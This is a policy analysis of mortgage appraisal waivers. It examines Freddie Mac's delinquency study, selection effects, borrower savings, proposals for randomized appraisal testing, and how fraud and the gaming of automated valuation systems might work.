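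Zillow lost every dollar it overpaid for a home. If it paid $400,000 for a home worth $350,000, it lost $50,000 plus the cost of holding and selling the home. A lender that lent 80% of that price to a buyer is owed $320,000 and loses money only if the borrower stops paying and a sale does not cover the debt and costs.

Adverse selection is also weaker in a purchase loan than it was for Zillow. Zillow's model helped to set the price, and the seller wanted that price to be as high as possible. With an appraisal waiver, the model only has to accept a price that the buyer and seller have already agreed on, and the buyer usually has a down payment at stake.

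Waivers still involve some selection, because the overvalued homes that get one are those the model overvalues too. In the example of 1,000 purchases, the 20 homes that the model misses are worth $350,000 each, but its estimates for them average about $385,000. The model's average error across all homes therefore understates its error on the bad loans that get a waiver.

A refinance, where appraisal waivers are most common, is closer to Zillow's position because there is no negotiated price, and the owner, who gains from a high valuation, knows about defects such as a leak in the basement.

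Some errors are also discovered sooner than others. Zillow had to resell the homes it bought, so it found out within months that it had paid too much. A lender has no reason to find out what a home was worth while the borrower keeps paying, so an overvaluation can stay hidden for years, especially while prices are rising.

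## What happened to the loans made without an appraisal?

So far, borrowers with appraisal waivers have fallen seriously behind on their payments less often than similar borrowers with appraisals. But a model selected which loans could go without an appraisal, most were refinances for well under the value of the home, and most date from years when house prices rose fast. The payment record is good evidence that the model selects safe loans, but much weaker evidence that an appraisal would have added nothing.

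### Freddie Mac's comparison

*Lowering Credit Risk* (Karamon and McManus, 2024) compared 3,261,955 loans that had an appraisal waiver with 2,278,352 that had an appraisal. Lenders made all the loans between May 2017 and June 2023, and all met the basic eligibility rules for ACE, Freddie Mac's waiver program. Karamon and McManus work for Freddie Mac, so they were evaluating their employer's program. The outcome was serious delinquency, meaning the borrower had been at least 90 days behind at some point before the end of 2023.

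During the pandemic, many borrowers paused their payments with Freddie Mac's permission, an arrangement called forbearance. Karamon and McManus calculated the results with and without those cases, because the pauses had more to do with lost income than with the value of the home.

Before any adjustment, 1.09% of the loans with waivers had become seriously delinquent, compared with 1.66% of the appraised ones. But borrowers with waivers were safer in other ways. They had slightly higher credit scores and lower debts relative to income, and 87% of them were refinancing, compared with 55% of those with appraisals. The next table shows the gap that remained after Karamon and McManus controlled for such differences.

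| Measure | Predicted rate without a waiver | Rate with a waiver | Reduction | Reduction in basis points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All serious delinquencies | 1.20% | 1.09% | 8.9% | 10.7 |
| Forbearance cases excluded | 0.64% | 0.55% | 13.9% | 8.8 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a gap of 10.7 basis points means 107 fewer delinquent borrowers per 100,000 loans. Across all the waived loans, the two gaps come to about 3,500 and 2,900 borrowers. Excluding forbearance makes the percentage larger and the number of borrowers smaller, because it removes about half of the delinquencies from both groups.

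The adjustment removed about four-fifths of the original 57-basis-point gap. If the differences Freddie Mac recorded explain that much, fairly small unrecorded differences could explain the rest.

### Making the two groups comparable

Karamon and McManus first reweighted the appraised loans to resemble the loans with waivers. They estimated each loan's probability *p* of having a waiver from its LTV, credit score, size, purpose, state and other features, then gave each appraised loan a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*).

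Suppose 80 of 100 refinances and 20 of 100 purchases have a waiver, which leaves 20 refinances and 80 purchases in the appraised group. Each appraised refinance gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each appraised purchase gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The weighted appraised group then counts as 80 refinances and 20 purchases, the same mix as the waived group.

With these weights, the two groups' delinquency rates were almost identical at first and then slowly diverged. Among loans made before the middle of 2020, 0.50% of the waived group had become seriously delinquent after 40 months, excluding forbearance, compared with 0.63% of the weighted appraised group.

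The figures in the table come from a logistic model, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* × waiver + controls

Here *p* is the probability of serious delinquency, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. The controls are the loan and borrower features above, plus the quarter the loan was made. After fitting the model, Karamon and McManus used it to predict the delinquency rate of the waived loans twice, once with their waivers and once as if they had none.

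The estimate of *β* was −0.076, excluding forbearance. If the waiver variable were 1 for a waived loan and 0 for an appraised one, as is usual, the odds would be only 7.3% lower with a waiver, about half the reported 13.9%. But Karamon and McManus interpret the coefficient as a difference from the average of the whole sample, which would make sense if their software coded waived loans as +1 and appraised loans as −1. The gap between the groups would then be twice the coefficient, or −0.152. That means 14.1% lower odds (exp(−0.152) = 0.859), which is close to the reported figure.

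This explanation is a reconstruction, but it also fits the other five results in the paper.

| Loans made | Forbearance cases | Coefficient | Reduction in odds if the gap is twice the coefficient | Reported reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to mid-2023 | Included | −0.048 | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| 2017 to mid-2023 | Excluded | −0.076 | 14.1% | 13.9% |
| 2017 to mid-2020 | Included | −0.069 | 12.9% | 12.2% |
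| 2017 to mid-2020 | Excluded | −0.108 | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Mid-2020 to mid-2023 | Included | −0.032 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Mid-2020 to mid-2023 | Excluded | −0.065 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

So the reported reductions are probably calculated correctly, and anyone who reads the coefficient in the usual way will understate them by half.

### How the model's choices affect the result

The appraised group includes both loans that didn't qualify for a waiver under the model and loans that did but for which the lender ordered an appraisal anyway. The comparison therefore reflects both how well the model sorts loans and any effect of the missing appraisal.

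Freddie Mac does not publish all its criteria for waiving appraisals, but Fannie Mae's illustrate the sorting. Fannie Mae will not base a waiver on an earlier appraisal that its software flagged for overvaluation (*Single-Family Credit Risk Management*, 2025). Homes with flagged appraisals therefore end up in the appraised group.

Sorting alone could produce much of the gap. Karamon and McManus note that Griffin and Maturana found loans were 34% more likely to become delinquent if the appraisal was more than 5% above a model's estimate. Suppose an ordinary loan has a 0.60% chance of serious delinquency and an overvalued one has a 0.80% chance, with or without an appraisal. If the model approves only ordinary loans for waivers, and a quarter of the loans it rejects are overvalued, the delinquency rate will be 0.60% for waived loans and 0.65% for the rest. The rate for waived loans will be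 about 8% lower even though waiving the appraisal had no effect on it.

That is close to the 8.9% reduction but well below 13.9%, and a quarter is probably too high a share for ordinary loans in these years, so sorting by value may explain only part of the gap. The model also rejects homes in poor condition and homes that are hard for it to value, and their owners may differ from other borrowers in ways that credit scores don't measure.

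Inside Mortgage Finance's *Generous Appraisals Hurt Loan Performance* (2018) describes an FHFA working paper which found that loans with appraisals above a model's estimate had more delinquencies, and that borrowers were slower to pay them off early. Loans made without an appraisal had fewer delinquencies and were repaid faster, as expected if the model screens out inflated values.

The model may also have been a better check than the appraiser. Appraisals on refinances have tended to be too high, so an appraised refinance with a recorded LTV of 75% may have a true LTV of 79%. If the model accepts fewer inflated values, waived loans have more equity than appraised loans with the same recorded LTV. That would be an advantage of the model over an appraisal, but using both might still be better than using the model alone.

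Karamon and McManus acknowledge the selection problem in a footnote and try to correct for it with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a loan gets a waiver but has no other connection to delinquency. Their variable was whether Freddie Mac's model had a value forecast for the home. Suppose 60% of loans on homes with a forecast have a waiver, compared with 10% of the others, and the two groups' delinquency rates are 0.70% and 0.73%. If the forecast affects delinquency only by making a waiver possible, then 50 extra waivers per 100 loans lowered the rate by 0.03 percentage points, and the effect of a waiver is twice that, a reduction of 0.06 points.

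The estimate from this method was 63% smaller than the ordinary one, or 57% smaller when forbearance cases were excluded. Either reduction would shrink the gaps in the first table to about 4 basis points. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either zero or the ordinary estimate. Even a gap of 4 basis points may make waivers look safer than they are, because homes without a forecast are probably unusual or in places with few sales, and their owners could be riskier for other reasons.

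Freddie Mac already has the data for a better comparison. In January 2018 lenders took up only about a quarter of its waiver offers, so many early loans passed the model and then got an appraisal anyway. Comparing those loans with the waived ones would remove the effect of the model's selection, since both groups passed it. Lenders may have ordered appraisals on the loans that worried them most, but this comparison would still come much closer to measuring the effect of skipping the appraisal.

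### Loans that borrowers paid off early

When a borrower refinances, the old loan ends and can no longer become delinquent. Karamon and McManus report that borrowers with a waiver were twice as likely as the comparison group to repay early among loans from before mid-2020, and 40% more likely among later loans.

This could matter a great deal. Suppose every open loan has a 0.2% chance of becoming seriously delinquent each year. In one group, 30% of the remaining borrowers repay in full at the end of each year, and in the other, 15% do. After four years, 0.51% of the first group and 0.64% of the second have become delinquent. The first group looks 20% safer, even though the loans in both groups were equally risky while they were open. That difference is close to the 19.2% reduction the study reports for the older loans.

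But the study's controls should remove some of this effect. Bosshardt and colleagues, the FHFA economists, measured the annual rate at which borrowers repaid principal early, about a year after the loan. In 2020 and early 2021 the rate was 6.7 percentage points higher for loans with a waiver. The difference fell to 1.5 points after they controlled for credit scores, type of lender, interest rate and other features. Borrowers with good credit and customers of nonbank lenders refinance more readily and also use waivers more.

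The average early repayment rate in that sample was about 33% a year. In the four-year example, raising that rate by 1.5 points lowers the delinquency count by only about 2%, while raising it by 6.7 points lowers the count by about 10%. The remaining association was also weaker for Freddie Mac's loans than for Fannie Mae's. On this evidence, early repayment explains little of the adjusted gap. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with the statement that Freddie Mac's waived borrowers were twice as likely to repay, unless that figure reflects differences the controls already cover. Karamon and McManus could have avoided the problem by estimating the monthly risk of delinquency among loans still open.

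Waivers may themselves make refinancing slightly more common. Bosshardt and colleagues suggest that a borrower who has used one expects less trouble next time, and that busy lenders in 2020 may have pursued borrowers whose loans they could process quickly. The link between waivers and refinancing was stronger for purchase loans, whose borrowers had more hassle to avoid, and it weakened from April 2021 as the refinancing rush slowed. Faster refinancing helps borrowers but costs mortgage investors money, because they are repaid when interest rates are low, and delinquency figures don't include that loss.

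### Low loan-to-value ratios and rising prices

Freddie Mac's waived loans had an average LTV of 64%. If a home accepted at $400,000 is really worth $350,000, or 12.5% less, a loan with that average LTV has a true LTV of only 73%. The lender would still have a good chance of recovering its money after a default, so most of these loans didn't depend much on an accurate valuation.

Only 13% of the waived loans, or about 424,000, were for purchases, and Freddie Mac limited purchase waivers to 80% LTV throughout the period. The study therefore contains no waived purchase loans above that limit, which the companies began allowing in 2025. It also doesn't report results for purchases separately.

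Rising prices made overvaluation even less important. Suppose the buyer of the home worth $350,000 borrowed $320,000, and local prices then rose by 30%. The home is now worth $455,000 and the LTV is about 70%. If the buyer loses a job, they can repay the debt by selling the home, and the original mistake never appears in the data. Almost four-fifths of the waived loans date from the second half of 2020 or later, and Karamon and McManus cite strong price growth as one reason the gap was smaller in that period.

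Fannie Mae's figures for June 2025 show how favorable the boom years were. Its loans from 2020 and 2021 had an average LTV of 46% at current prices, and 0.36% were seriously delinquent, compared with 63% and 0.88% for its loans from 2022. These figures cover loans with and without appraisals. The 2022 borrowers also had lower credit scores and probably higher interest rates, so price growth explains only part of the difference.

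Delinquency is also a poor measure of how well an appraisal protects the lender. Borrowers usually fall behind because they lose income, whatever the home is worth. The appraised value matters more later, if the lender has to sell the home to recover the debt. If loans with waived appraisals become delinquent 13.9% less often but the lender loses 16% more on each delinquency, its total losses are about the same.

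A few bad valuations could produce that difference. Most delinquent borrowers catch up or sell, so suppose the average loss per delinquent loan is $10,000. A 16% increase would be $1,600 per loan, or $160,000 per 100 loans. If a $50,000 overvaluation adds its full amount to the loss, about three more such homes per 100 delinquent loans would be enough.

Older research suggests that appraisals may be more informative about losses than about delinquency. In a 2007 working paper on government-insured loans, cited by Karamon and McManus, Kelly found that model estimates helped predict both delinquencies and the insurance claims lenders filed for their losses, while ratios based on appraisals predicted only the claims. A study of losses on loans with waived appraisals could therefore reach a different conclusion from a study of delinquencies, though Freddie Mac's loans of this kind may have produced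 too few losses for a clear result.

### Purchases with small down payments

Critics worry most about the newer waivers on purchases above 80% LTV. Valuation Review's *Appraisal organizations respond to FHFA appraisal waivers* (2024) describes a joint letter of concern from several appraisers' groups, whose members lose work when waivers spread. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), which has no such interest and commented on behalf of low-income clients, had already called the growing use of waivers and valuation models "cause for concern".

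Neither the two companies nor any rating agency or academic seems to have published a default study of these loans. The closest thing is a comparison by AEI, which the Appraisal Institute summarized in December 2025. Even among loans with similar LTVs, those with waivers had lower average default rates. The Appraisal Institute opposes waivers, but it took this as a sign of strict credit standards and careful management of the model.

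This comparison probably doesn't count actual defaults. The summary covers waivers on purchases up to September 2025, and loans that new have had little time to default. AEI's housing researchers also publish a "mortgage default rate" that estimates how loans would perform in a severe downturn, based on features such as credit score and debt. If the comparison uses that measure, the finding means that borrowers with waivers looked safer on those features. It would not show whether their homes were worth the price.

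Fannie Mae began allowing plain waivers on purchase loans with LTVs between 80% and 90% in early 2025, and useful results on those loans will take years. In Freddie Mac's older loans, the gap between waived and appraised loans took about 50 months to exceed 12 basis points. Fannie Mae's change will not be 50 months old until the spring of 2029.

The number of delinquent loans will also be small. Fannie Mae has recently financed about 180,000 home purchases a quarter. If a fifth of them fall in this band and 9% of those have waivers, two years of lending produces about 26,000 waived loans. If 1% of these become seriously delinquent, the count is 260, and chance alone could move it by about 12% in either direction. A problem as large as the benefit that Freddie Mac reported could easily go unnoticed.

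Conditions have since become less favorable. In June 2026, 0.94% of Fannie Mae's loans from 2023 were seriously delinquent, up from 0.60% a year earlier (Fannie Mae, 2026). Freddie Mac's overall rate rose by 5 basis points over the same year to 0.60%, mainly because of loans made in 2022 and later (Freddie Mac, 2026). *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year while setting aside more* (Once, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae's executives warned in October of more delinquencies to come. These figures do not separate loans with waivers from appraised loans, so they do not show that waivers caused the increase. However, the rise in delinquencies may soon make better evidence possible. Since March 2020, the companies have disclosed which loans have waivers, so outside researchers could compare recent loans with and without them, although they cannot see which loans the model rejected.

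### What borrowers saved

Fannie Mae (2026) estimates that its alternatives to a full appraisal have saved borrowers $3 billion since 2018. This is based on 5.34 million loans at about $550 each, which comes to $2.94 billion. Karamon and McManus similarly estimate savings of $1.63 billion from Freddie Mac's waivers up to June 2023, at $500 each.

Most of Fannie Mae's total comes from the refinancing boom. Its *Value Acceptance + Property Data Fact Sheet* (2024) put savings for 2020 to 2022 at more than $2.1 billion, assuming $500 per loan. That implies about 4.2 million loans, or nearly 80% of the number up to June 2026. The current pace is much slower. The *Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results Webcast* (2026) reports that about 76,000 households saved $45 million in the quarter, or roughly $180 million a year at that rate.

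The Appraisal Institute objects that the $3 billion represents fees that borrowers did not pay, not their net savings. Its own members would have earned much of that money, but the point is correct. Fannie Mae has not said whether it deducted the charge for property data collection. Deducting it would probably make little difference. If one in five borrowers paid $200 for a visit, the average saving would fall by $40.

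The Appraisal Institute also notes that most of the savings went to people refinancing, for whom the lower interest rate mattered far more than the fee. A saved fee is worth as much on a refinance as on a purchase. But the objection is stronger when someone uses the long record of safe refinances to justify waivers on purchases.

A purchase waiver also takes away the buyer's chance to renegotiate after a low appraisal. By the earlier estimate, waiving 100 appraisals on purchases that the model supports means one or two fewer price cuts, worth perhaps $10,000 each on a $400,000 home. Together, the 100 buyers lose $10,000 to $20,000 in price cuts and save $55,000 in fees. They save money on average, but the few who would have got a price cut lose far more than the $550 fee they each avoid.

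The time saved is harder to value. The usual estimate of seven to ten days dates from 2018. Teikari and colleagues apply the same range to waivers that require property data collection, which seems too generous because someone still has to arrange a visit. A faster closing could be worth more than the fee to a buyer competing with cash offers, but very little to someone refinancing.

For the loans in Freddie Mac's study, the fees saved were probably larger than any credit losses that waivers caused. If we make the very pessimistic assumption that every seriously delinquent waived loan lost an extra $50,000 because nobody appraised the home, the extra loss would average $275 per waived loan at a delinquency rate of 0.55%, and $545 at a rate of 1.09%.

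Skipping appraisals could cost more in a crash. If 5% of loans became seriously delinquent and an appraisal would have prevented a $50,000 loss on one in ten of them, the cost would average $250 across all the loans. If an appraisal would have prevented that loss on 22% of the delinquent loans, the average would be $550. A share that high seems unlikely for ordinary refinances, given how rarely appraisers contradict a value that the model supports, but less so for purchases with small down payments, where more borrowers default and there is little equity to cover a valuation error. The borrower also keeps the saving from skipping the appraisal, while Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, mortgage insurers and investors bear most of the loss, so the people who choose the waiver have little reason to weigh the saving against the possible loss.

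### Ordering appraisals at random

The companies could run a much better test by ordering appraisals on a random sample of the loans their models have already approved for a waiver. The loans with and without appraisals should then differ in nothing else. Federal rules call for random testing of valuation models, but testing a model's estimates does not show what an appraiser would have changed.

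The experiment would be cheap if its main purpose were to count the problems that waivers miss. Fannie Mae could buy 10,000 appraisals on approved purchases for $5.5 million, about an eighth of the fees it says borrowers saved in the second quarter of 2026. If 3.2% of the appraisals were below the contract price, as in earlier data on homes that its model valued above the price, the true rate would probably be between 2.9% and 3.5%. The companies could also count leaking roofs, unfinished work and wrong floor areas, and track whether buyers with low appraisals paid less, borrowed less or gave up the purchase.

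Half of the appraisers should not know the contract price. Otherwise, a low rate of objections could mean either that the model made good choices or that the appraisers confirmed the price as usual. Appraisers without the price would report many more low values, most of them ordinary disagreements, so the companies would need later sale prices to learn which low values were right.

Lenders would have to act on the appraisals in the normal way, because it would be hard to justify letting a family overpay when the lender had an appraisal on file showing that the price was too high. Lenders could learn more about how well appraisals predict losses if they filed them unread and checked years later whether the loans with low appraisals had larger losses.

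Measuring the effect on defaults would take far more loans. With a delinquency rate of 0.55%, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference needs about 140,000 appraised loans, even if the waived group is much larger. That would cost about $77 million and use almost every loan that gets a waiver from Fannie Mae in six months. At a delinquency rate of 2%, the test would need only about 39,000. It therefore makes sense to sample purchase loans above 80% LTV most heavily, because they should default more often and an overvaluation is more likely to cause a loss.

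## Does removing the appraisal make fraud easier?

Removing the appraisal probably makes some kinds of mortgage fraud harder, because nobody can bribe a model, and others easier, because a model can't detect problems such as a missing kitchen. There don't seem to be any public figures comparing fraud rates on loans with and without waivers, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Frauds with and without a corrupt appraiser

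Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists 13 types of mortgage fraud, and only three concern the property: a false value, a false description of the home or the comparable sales, and a "flip" based on an inflated appraisal or other false characteristics. The rest include invented income, stolen identities and loans sold twice. Appraisers can do little about most of those, but an appraiser who finds tenants in a house may expose a borrower who claims to live there.

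A fraudulent flip usually needs someone to support a false price. Suppose a fraudster buys a run-down house for $250,000 and sells it for $400,000 to a straw buyer, who lends their name and credit score for a fee. The fraudster secretly provides the $80,000 down payment, and a lender provides the other $320,000. The fraudster receives both sums from the sale and makes $70,000 before costs. The straw buyer then stops paying the loan, and the lender is left with a house worth $250,000.

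Suppose a house sold for $250,000 a few months ago and a fraudster now wants a loan based on a contract price of $400,000. If the lender requires an appraisal, the fraudster can pay an appraiser to report $400,000, or hope that an honest one confirms the contract price, as most do. A waiver requires the valuation model to accept that price. It probably won't, so a waiver is a poor way to commit fraud when the price is far above a recent sale. It may work better when the last sale is old or the inflation is small.

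New York's lawsuit against eAppraiseIT, which led to the 2009 code of conduct, alleged that appraisers were pressured on a much larger scale to support inflated prices. A waiver removes the appraiser who would face that pressure. Lyle Radke of Fannie Mae told Peck that the company had seen appraisals that misdescribed homes, sometimes by mistake and sometimes through fraud, but that the rate of fraud was low. If so, removing corrupt appraisers prevents only a small amount of fraud.

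Other frauds work only if no honest person visits the house. Suppose an owner refinances a home after a flood that rotted the floors. The last appraisal describes the home as in good condition, and the owner gives its value as $400,000, although it is now worth $330,000. The model has no record of the flood and accepts the figure. The owner borrows $280,000, which is 70% of the stated value but 85% of the actual value.

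The owner can do this without an accomplice. The lender would have to order an appraisal if it knew about the damage, but nobody has told it. An appraiser who visited would very likely see the floors, and even one who tends to confirm prices would find it hard to leave them out of the report. For this kind of fraud, the visit matters more than whether the appraiser judges the value independently.

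### The dispute over gaming

The main argument about waivers and fraud is over gaming, which means changing an automated system's inputs until it gives the desired answer. Edward Pinto, who co-directs AEI's Housing Center, told Peck that this happened when lenders adopted automated underwriting in the late 1990s. Loan officers could submit the same loan to Fannie Mae several times, with a higher income each time, until the system approved it without asking for documents. Pinto expects the industry to do the same with waivers: "When the market finds something like this, they'll figure out how to game it."

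Radke replied that a waiver gives lenders the opposite incentive. A higher income made the old system less demanding, but a higher home value makes a waiver less likely. A loan officer who wants a waiver therefore has an incentive to lower the value, which makes the loan safer.

Radke is right about the direction, but a borrower who needs a large loan wants the highest value that passes, not the lowest. Suppose a model values a home at $400,000 and accepts any submitted value up to 10% above its estimate. The real tolerance is secret, so 10% is only an illustration. The highest value that passes is then $440,000. A 90% loan on that value is $396,000, which is 99% of the model's own estimate.

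The true LTV is the recorded LTV multiplied by the accepted value and divided by the true value, so it rises as the borrower uses more of the tolerance. The table assumes the model's estimate is exactly right.

| Recorded LTV | True LTV if the value is 5% too high | True LTV if the value is 10% too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| 97% | 101.9% | 106.7% |

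The model's own errors add to this. If its estimate of $400,000 is 10% too high, the home is worth about $364,000, and the $396,000 loan has a true LTV of 109%.

If nothing restricted resubmissions, a loan officer could find the limit quickly. An officer who knew only that it lay between $400,000 and $480,000 could try the middle of the range and keep halving it, finding the limit to within $5,000 in four submissions. The value test therefore caps the gain from gaming but does not prevent it. With a narrow tolerance the gain would be small, but a wide one would leave a lender with almost no protection at 90% LTV.

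How easy the fraud is also depends on whether the loan is for a purchase or a refinance. On a purchase, the lender has to enter the contract price, so the buyer and seller would have to write a false one. They could agree on $400,000, put $440,000 in the contract, and have the seller secretly return $40,000. The buyer would appear to put down $44,000 but really put down $4,000. This is plainly fraud, and it requires a willing seller.

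On a refinance, the owner or lender enters an estimate, and an optimistic estimate is hard to tell from a dishonest one. But the rules limit the damage when the owner takes out cash. At the 70% limit that Freddie Mac set in 2020, an owner who used the whole 10% tolerance could borrow $308,000 instead of $280,000 against the $400,000 home, and the true LTV would be 77%. Refinances without cash out are more worrying because their limit is 90%, though these borrowers usually owe most of the money already.

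An appraiser might not do better. Most appraisers who read a contract for $440,000 will report at least that much if they can justify it, so they too have an unofficial tolerance. But it varies between appraisers, and nobody can test it many times in one afternoon.

### What the evidence on gaming amounts to

Radke's argument covers only the home's value, but the system's decision also depends on other features of the loan. A thread on an appraisers' forum, *Waivers 50%. Hybrids 30%*, reproduces an anonymous appraiser's story about a loan officer during the refinancing boom. In the story, the loan officer submitted the same file up to a dozen times until a waiver appeared, changing either the estimated value or the gift letters that made the borrower's savings look larger. This reportedly worked 30% to 40% of the time.

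The story is second-hand and unverified. If it is true, the changes to the value could be consistent with Radke's account, since the loan officer may have been lowering the value. The false gift letters are not consistent with it, because invented savings make a loan look safer than it is.

In the same thread, someone identified only as "GSE Guy" replies that borrowers' finances become clearer as a lender works on an application, so the software must allow changes. The software reassesses the loan after every material change, and can withdraw an offer as well as make one. This is a good reason to allow resubmissions, but it also means a high number of them alone proves little.

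Lenders can legally try more than one model. As Working RE reported in 2021, AEI noted that a lender that is refused a waiver by one company can submit the loan to the other, and that the appraisal then becomes "the third bite at the apple". If neither company's model is biased, both have errors with a standard deviation of 10%, and those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the higher of the two estimates will be about 4% too high on average. This can happen without anyone lying, because the lender only has to use whichever company grants the waiver.

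*Response to FHFA's Appraisal Waiver RFI*, an unsigned public comment from around 2021, describes lenders doing this and trying to reverse-engineer the waiver rules. The comment gives no data, and its concern was that lenders would use the rules to find and solicit eligible borrowers, which is marketing rather than fraud. But a lender that has worked out the rules could also use them to commit fraud.

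The best evidence against widespread gaming comes from Pinto's own group at AEI. Using its own valuation model, the group found in 2021 that accepted values on refinances with waivers were generally slightly lower than appraised values. If loan officers had been pushing estimates up to the limit on a large scale, one would expect the accepted values to be higher. The finding is only partly reassuring, since a value slightly below an inflated refinance appraisal can still be inflated. It also predates the higher limits on purchases.

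Pinto also suggested that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which compete for lenders' business, might loosen its model to win more of it. He compared this to "the house changing the odds as opposed to the players". Radke's reply does not address this possibility. If it happened, the good payment record of older waivers would be a poor guide to how newer ones will perform. Freddie Mac describes its default study's results as specific to the decision logic its program used.

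Pinto's history gives good reason to worry about resubmission, but Radke is right that income and value differ. Serious gaming of values seems most likely where the tolerance is wide, the recorded LTV is high, and there is no negotiated price. Federal rules now require lenders to protect the valuation models they use against data manipulation.

### Waivers just below the old 80% limit

If lenders were adjusting loans to get waivers, waivers might be unusually common just inside the eligibility limit. They were, before the limit on purchase loans rose from 80% to 90% LTV. Valuation Review quotes Sandra Adomatis, then president of the Appraisal Institute, as saying that about 40% of purchase loans between 76% and 80% LTV had a waiver in July 2024, according to AEI. That was triple the share between 71% and 75%. At lower LTVs, the share had fallen as the LTV rose, as one would expect from a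 cautious system.

The pattern Adomatis called strange has several innocent explanations. Buyers often put down exactly 20% to avoid mortgage insurance, so there are many more loans at 80% of the home's value than at 75%. That does not explain why a larger share of the loans at 80% would have waivers. But it is unclear whether the 40% is the share of loans in the band that had waivers or the band's share of all purchase waivers, because Adomatis's statement also refers to "the highest percentage of appraisal waivers". If it is the band's share of all purchase waivers, the popularity of 20% down payments could explain most of the pattern.

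If the figure does describe a share of loans, the buyers at 80% may have been better candidates for a waiver. Bosshardt and colleagues found waivers more common among borrowers with high credit scores and low debts relative to income. Some buyers may also have made slightly larger down payments to get down to 80%, which makes the loan safer. Checking whether these factors explain a threefold difference would require a breakdown by credit score and type of home.

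A less reassuring explanation also involves no fraud. Buyers with a loan-to-value ratio of exactly 80% have the most to lose from a slightly low appraisal, so they and their loan officers have more reason than others to accept a waiver. This is allowed, but it means the loans that get waivers tend to be those for which an independent valuation would be most inconvenient.

The suspicious explanation is that loan officers or buyers changed the figures until the loan fitted under the limit. On a purchase, they could do this honestly by reducing the loan or dishonestly by inflating the contract price, and we cannot tell from the concentration alone which they did.

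The companies could settle much of this by publishing the number of waivers they offer and the number lenders accept at each LTV. A jump in offers at 80% would point to the model or to the borrowers who cluster there, while a jump in acceptances would suggest that buyers were avoiding appraisals. The unsigned comment to the FHFA also recommended watching acceptance rates, as a warning sign of inflated home prices.

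If people could steer loans under whatever limit applied, waivers should now be common just below the new limit of 90%. The highest waiver share the Appraisal Institute has reported for Fannie Mae's whole 80% to 90% band is about 17%, in September 2025, which is far below 40%. But an average across the band could hide a concentration in the top one or two percentage points.

### What happened when lenders stopped checking income

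The closest historical parallel is the stated-income loan, popular before 2008, for which lenders did not verify the income borrowers reported. People in the industry called these "liar's loans". *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) examines all 721,767 loans that one large national lender made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans, for which the lender skipped some or all of the usual checks of income and other finances.

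Jiang and colleagues did not know these borrowers' true incomes, so they estimated them. Among borrowers who had documented their income, they measured how income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, neighborhood and year. They used those relationships to predict the incomes of similar borrowers who had not documented theirs. If a borrower reported $8,000 a month and the prediction was $6,200, the $1,800 difference, 29% of the predicted income, counted as likely exaggeration.

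The low-documentation borrowers reported incomes that averaged 28.7% above the prediction, with a median of 20.0%. The study left out self-employed people, who often have good reasons for lacking standard documents. Its prediction formula explained only 7% of the variation in documented incomes, so it is a poor guide to any one borrower's income, but random errors should largely cancel out in an average over so many borrowers. The main assumption is that people who skipped documentation did not really earn more than similar people who provided it. Jiang and colleagues consider this conservative, because a high verified income would have helped a borrower get better terms.

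The low-documentation loans performed much worse, and the information in the bank's files explained almost none of the difference. The table shows how much higher their delinquency rate was, in percentage points.

| Who arranged the loan | Extra delinquency | Part explained by recorded characteristics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank itself | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Brokers with a long-term link to the bank | 10.6 | 0.9 |
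| Independent brokers | 7.7 | −0.4 |

So on paper, the borrowers looked about as safe as everyone else. But among loans from independent brokers with the same terms, a one-standard-deviation increase in exaggeration went with a delinquency rate 1.4 points higher. When Jiang and colleagues also counted the larger loans that a higher stated income allowed, the difference was 4.0 points, about half of the gap in the table. They ran the same test on borrowers who had documented their income and found that an income above the prediction went with slightly lower delinquency, as one would expect if the extra income was real.

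Mian and Sufi (2015), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, reached a similar conclusion using zip-code data. They measured overstatement as the difference between the growth of income on mortgage applications and the growth of income on tax returns from 2002 to 2005. Richer people moving into a zip code could also produce this difference, but the zip codes where it was largest later had high default rates and falling incomes, which would be unlikely if richer people had moved in.

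Dropping the income check also changed who applied. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) found that most of the extra risk came from borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to, and that these borrowers were more likely to exaggerate it. They warned that abolishing loans without income checks would shut out self-employed people who could not easily document their income.

With an appraisal waiver, the home's value still has to pass an independent test, whereas the income on a stated-income loan often faced none. Jiang and colleagues found that low-documentation loans cost an extra 8 to 30 basis points in interest. Paying more to avoid documenting income suggests that the documents would not support the income claimed. Accepting a waiver, by contrast, saves about $550, so honest borrowers have good reason to accept one, and the choice reveals much less about them.

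The consequences also differ, because a borrower who exaggerates their income may be unable to make the payments, whereas one with an overvalued home may pay without difficulty for 30 years. The study also covers only one aggressive lender, which got nearly 90% of its loans through third parties and made them just before house prices collapsed. The size of its results therefore should not carry over to waivers.

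Appraisal waivers most resemble stated-income loans when a refinance relies on an optimistic estimate, because the person supplying the number gains if it is high. LaCour-Little and Yang (2009), in *Taking the Lie Out of Liar Loans*, studied stated-income loans from affiliates of the investment bank Bear Stearns and found higher default rates after allowing for other risks. They then simulated an automated rule that rejected applications with a large likely overstatement of income, to estimate how many defaults it could have prevented. A waiver system is more like that simulated lender than the real lenders of 2006, which is why the quality of its model matters so much.

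### The checks that replace a person

Fannie Mae has several defenses against fraud on loans without an appraisal, but most lead to a warning or a later investigation, and few would stop a suspicious loan immediately.

Limits on resubmitting loans to automated underwriting systems are weak. National Mortgage Professional's *Limits to Running AUS Transactions* (2014) told loan officers that the guidelines generally set no maximum number of submissions. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) describes a message that alerts lenders when an unusually high number of resubmissions "may be the result of data manipulation". The message does not change the system's recommendation, and the lender's own loan officer may be responsible for the manipulation.

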